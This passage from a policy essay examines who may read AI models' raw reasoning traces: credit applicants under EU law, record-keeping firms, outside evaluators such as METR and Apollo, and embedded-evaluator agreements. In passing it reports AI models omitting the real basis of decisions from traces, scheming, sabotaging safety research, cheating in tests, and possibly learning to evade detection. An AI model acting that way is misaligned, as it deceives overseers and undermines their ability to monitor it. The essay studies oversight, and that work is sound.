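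A raw trace would be a poor way to meet this duty. It may run to many pages, and it may leave out what produced the decision, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces usually did in Anthropic's hint experiment. If the bank's model relied on the applicant's postcode without mentioning it, the trace would give a false impression of the principles actually applied. The bank could discover that reliance without the trace by running the application again with a different postcode.

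The applicant might still want the trace as evidence. A line such as "this postcode has a lot of defaults" would suggest what to challenge, though its absence would prove little.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to an explanation for some decisions that people make using a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The EU is introducing the rules for high-risk systems in stages. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that receives only a summary from the model company can't pass on the trace, but it can describe the data it supplied, the weight it gave the model's recommendation and the checks its staff made.

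An applicant could also argue that the trace contains their personal data, which they have a separate right to obtain. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. But in 2014 it had ruled that the legal analysis of a residence permit application was not itself personal data. A trace that assesses a loan applicant resembles both, and no court appears to have decided whether it is personal data.

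A successful claim wouldn't make the trace public. In the Austrian case, the court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge could likewise read a bank's trace and decide how much of it to disclose to the person.

### Firms that keep records of automated work

Some firms need to show later what an automated system did. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't expressly require those logs to include a model's reasoning.

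For many disputes, such as one over the travel booking, the action log is enough. A bank accused of discrimination needs the trace more, because the dispute is about why the model made its recommendation. An encrypted block isn't much use as a record, because the bank would depend on the provider to decrypt it, and the provider might no longer support the model or the key when the dispute arises.

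Storing raw traces would put private information at risk. The traces recovered from published session logs contained passwords and home addresses, and a bank's might contain a lot more. A contract could instead require the model company to keep the traces for an agreed time and release them to the bank or a court during a dispute. This would preserve the evidence without giving the bank a supply of traces to copy, though both sides would have to trust the company to keep the originals unchanged.

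### What evaluators have been allowed to read

Evaluators have the strongest claim to the raw text, because they often need to study the reasoning itself. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on models that secretly pursue their own aims, and wrote that the results depended on being able to "read and trust" the models' reasoning.

Outside testers have had uneven access to raw traces. When AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full traces of the three Claude models but not those of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several organisations received direct access to traces. It also includes extracts from contracts with outside testers, which required OpenAI's written approval before publication and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

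In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw traces. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

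METR had better terms in its pilot risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts. Readers couldn't inspect the redacted evidence, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

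Reading traces before a release also has limits. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fairly overt and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If later models appeared better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thought a traditional test before release could not rule this out. To do so, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

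### What EU rules offer evaluators and regulators

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the models' chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help them comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models.

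The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train on their tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases. These publication rights are much stronger than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

Under a separate part of the chapter, signatories must normally have outside evaluators test a new model before release and give them traces "as appropriate". At least 20 business days is considered suitable for most tests.

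Several qualifications weaken these duties. A company can avoid them for a model that is no riskier than an existing safe one. It also chooses the evaluators and makes the first judgment about how many are enough. If it searches early and can't find qualified evaluators for the tests before release, it can proceed without them as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

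Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate an advanced model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can request access through the programming interface or other technical means. This wording seems broad enough to include raw traces, though it doesn't mention them. The company can't choose its examiner, and the Commission can examine traces without publishing them.

### What became of the September pledges

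On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between companies and evaluators in the absence of uniform rules.

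Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Presumably, then, they can read raw traces from Anthropic's tests and internal work, but not from customers' conversations.

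Excluding architectural details matters because, as Davies and Bearman argued, evaluators need some of them to judge how much a trace can reveal. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

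Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, where the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started, need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their terms:

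| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether their reasoning would reveal it | OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including records of training attempts | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
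| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

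Mowshowitz welcomed the work but argued that it fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain staff, and none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. These are reasonable objections to a claim of employee-level access, but the agreements with Apollo and METR still cover questions that an outsider testing the finished model could hardly answer.

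In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would hinder even an evaluator with full access to the traces, because staff often know which traces are worth reading.

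### Five ways to limit access

Developers and researchers have suggested several ways to limit access to raw traces. During the Gemini dispute, VentureBeat raised the possibility of a "developer mode" that would restore raw thoughts for those who wanted them. Users in *Massive Regression* proposed showing traces in Google's own apps but not through the API, capping daily requests for them, or restricting them to accounts with billing details or proof of identity.

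A company could also provide full traces by contract. In May 2025 Anthropic told customers who needed Claude 4's raw traces for advanced prompt engineering to contact its sales team about a "Developer Mode". A company could give vetted outsiders access for research, as signatories of the EU code must do.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, proposes different kinds of access for different groups. Businesses using AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they could audit. The post doesn't specify how to verify recipients or who would decide what counts as critical.

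| Proposal | Objection it mainly answers | Objections it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developer mode | Traces confuse ordinary users | Copying; dangerous text; pressure to polish traces |
| Verified or paying accounts, with a daily cap | Anonymous misuse and cheap bulk copying | Copying through many accounts; complaints from customers |
| Full traces by contract | Copying by unknown customers | Leaks; pressure from large customers; small developers left out |
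| Vetted researchers | Copying by competitors; pressure from paying customers | Leaks; the company's choice of researchers |
| Graduated scheme | The same objections, to differing degrees for each group | Disputes over who qualifies; leaks from any group |

A daily cap on raw traces gives limited protection. With a limit of 50 a day, one account could collect 1,000 traces in 20 days, as many examples as were used to train s1. The cluster of more than 15,000 users that OpenAI linked to trace extraction could collect 750,000 in a day, close to the total DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Identity checks would make such a network harder to build, though a competitor could pay real people to open accounts. Showing traces only on a web page, and not through the API, would stop simple automated collection, but a program can also operate a web page.

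A contract can limit the use of traces to one project and forbid sharing, and the company would know which customer to sue for a breach. For developers, access under contract is the most useful option after open access, since they could compare the travel assistant's trace with its log. But it does the least to address the monitoring argument, because the customers reading the traces would be those with the most power to demand cleaner ones.

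None of these schemes removes dangerous text or private data by itself. A company could filter dangerous passages for developers, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and give the unfiltered text only to evaluators with a reason to read it. For example, an evaluator looking for hidden hacking advice would learn little from a trace with that advice removed.

### Leaks and the choice of examiners

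Every extra reader of raw traces makes a leak more likely, and evaluators are attractive targets because they work with several companies. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the traces on their own equipment. METR's six evaluators use Anthropic's hardware, and their colleagues at METR can't see their work, even if those colleagues collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects against copying better than any of the schemes for customers, because six people reading on company machines can't easily extract the thousands of traces a competitor would want. But it also makes the evaluators depend on the company for everything they see.

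Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks don't choose their examiners. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

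Nonprofits that fund their own work avoid some of this conflict, but they still need the company's permission to get access again. Publishing the access terms, as METR and Apollo do, helps readers judge a report but doesn't help an evaluator whose application the company rejected.

In the EU, a national regulator already decides which researchers qualify for access to data from social media and other large online platforms, and the platform must normally provide it. A similar rule for traces would let a regulator, rather than the model company, choose the researchers, while keeping the traces confidential. The regulator would need staff who could judge the applications, and it would have to settle disputes over trade secrets quickly enough for the findings to be useful before the company replaced the model.
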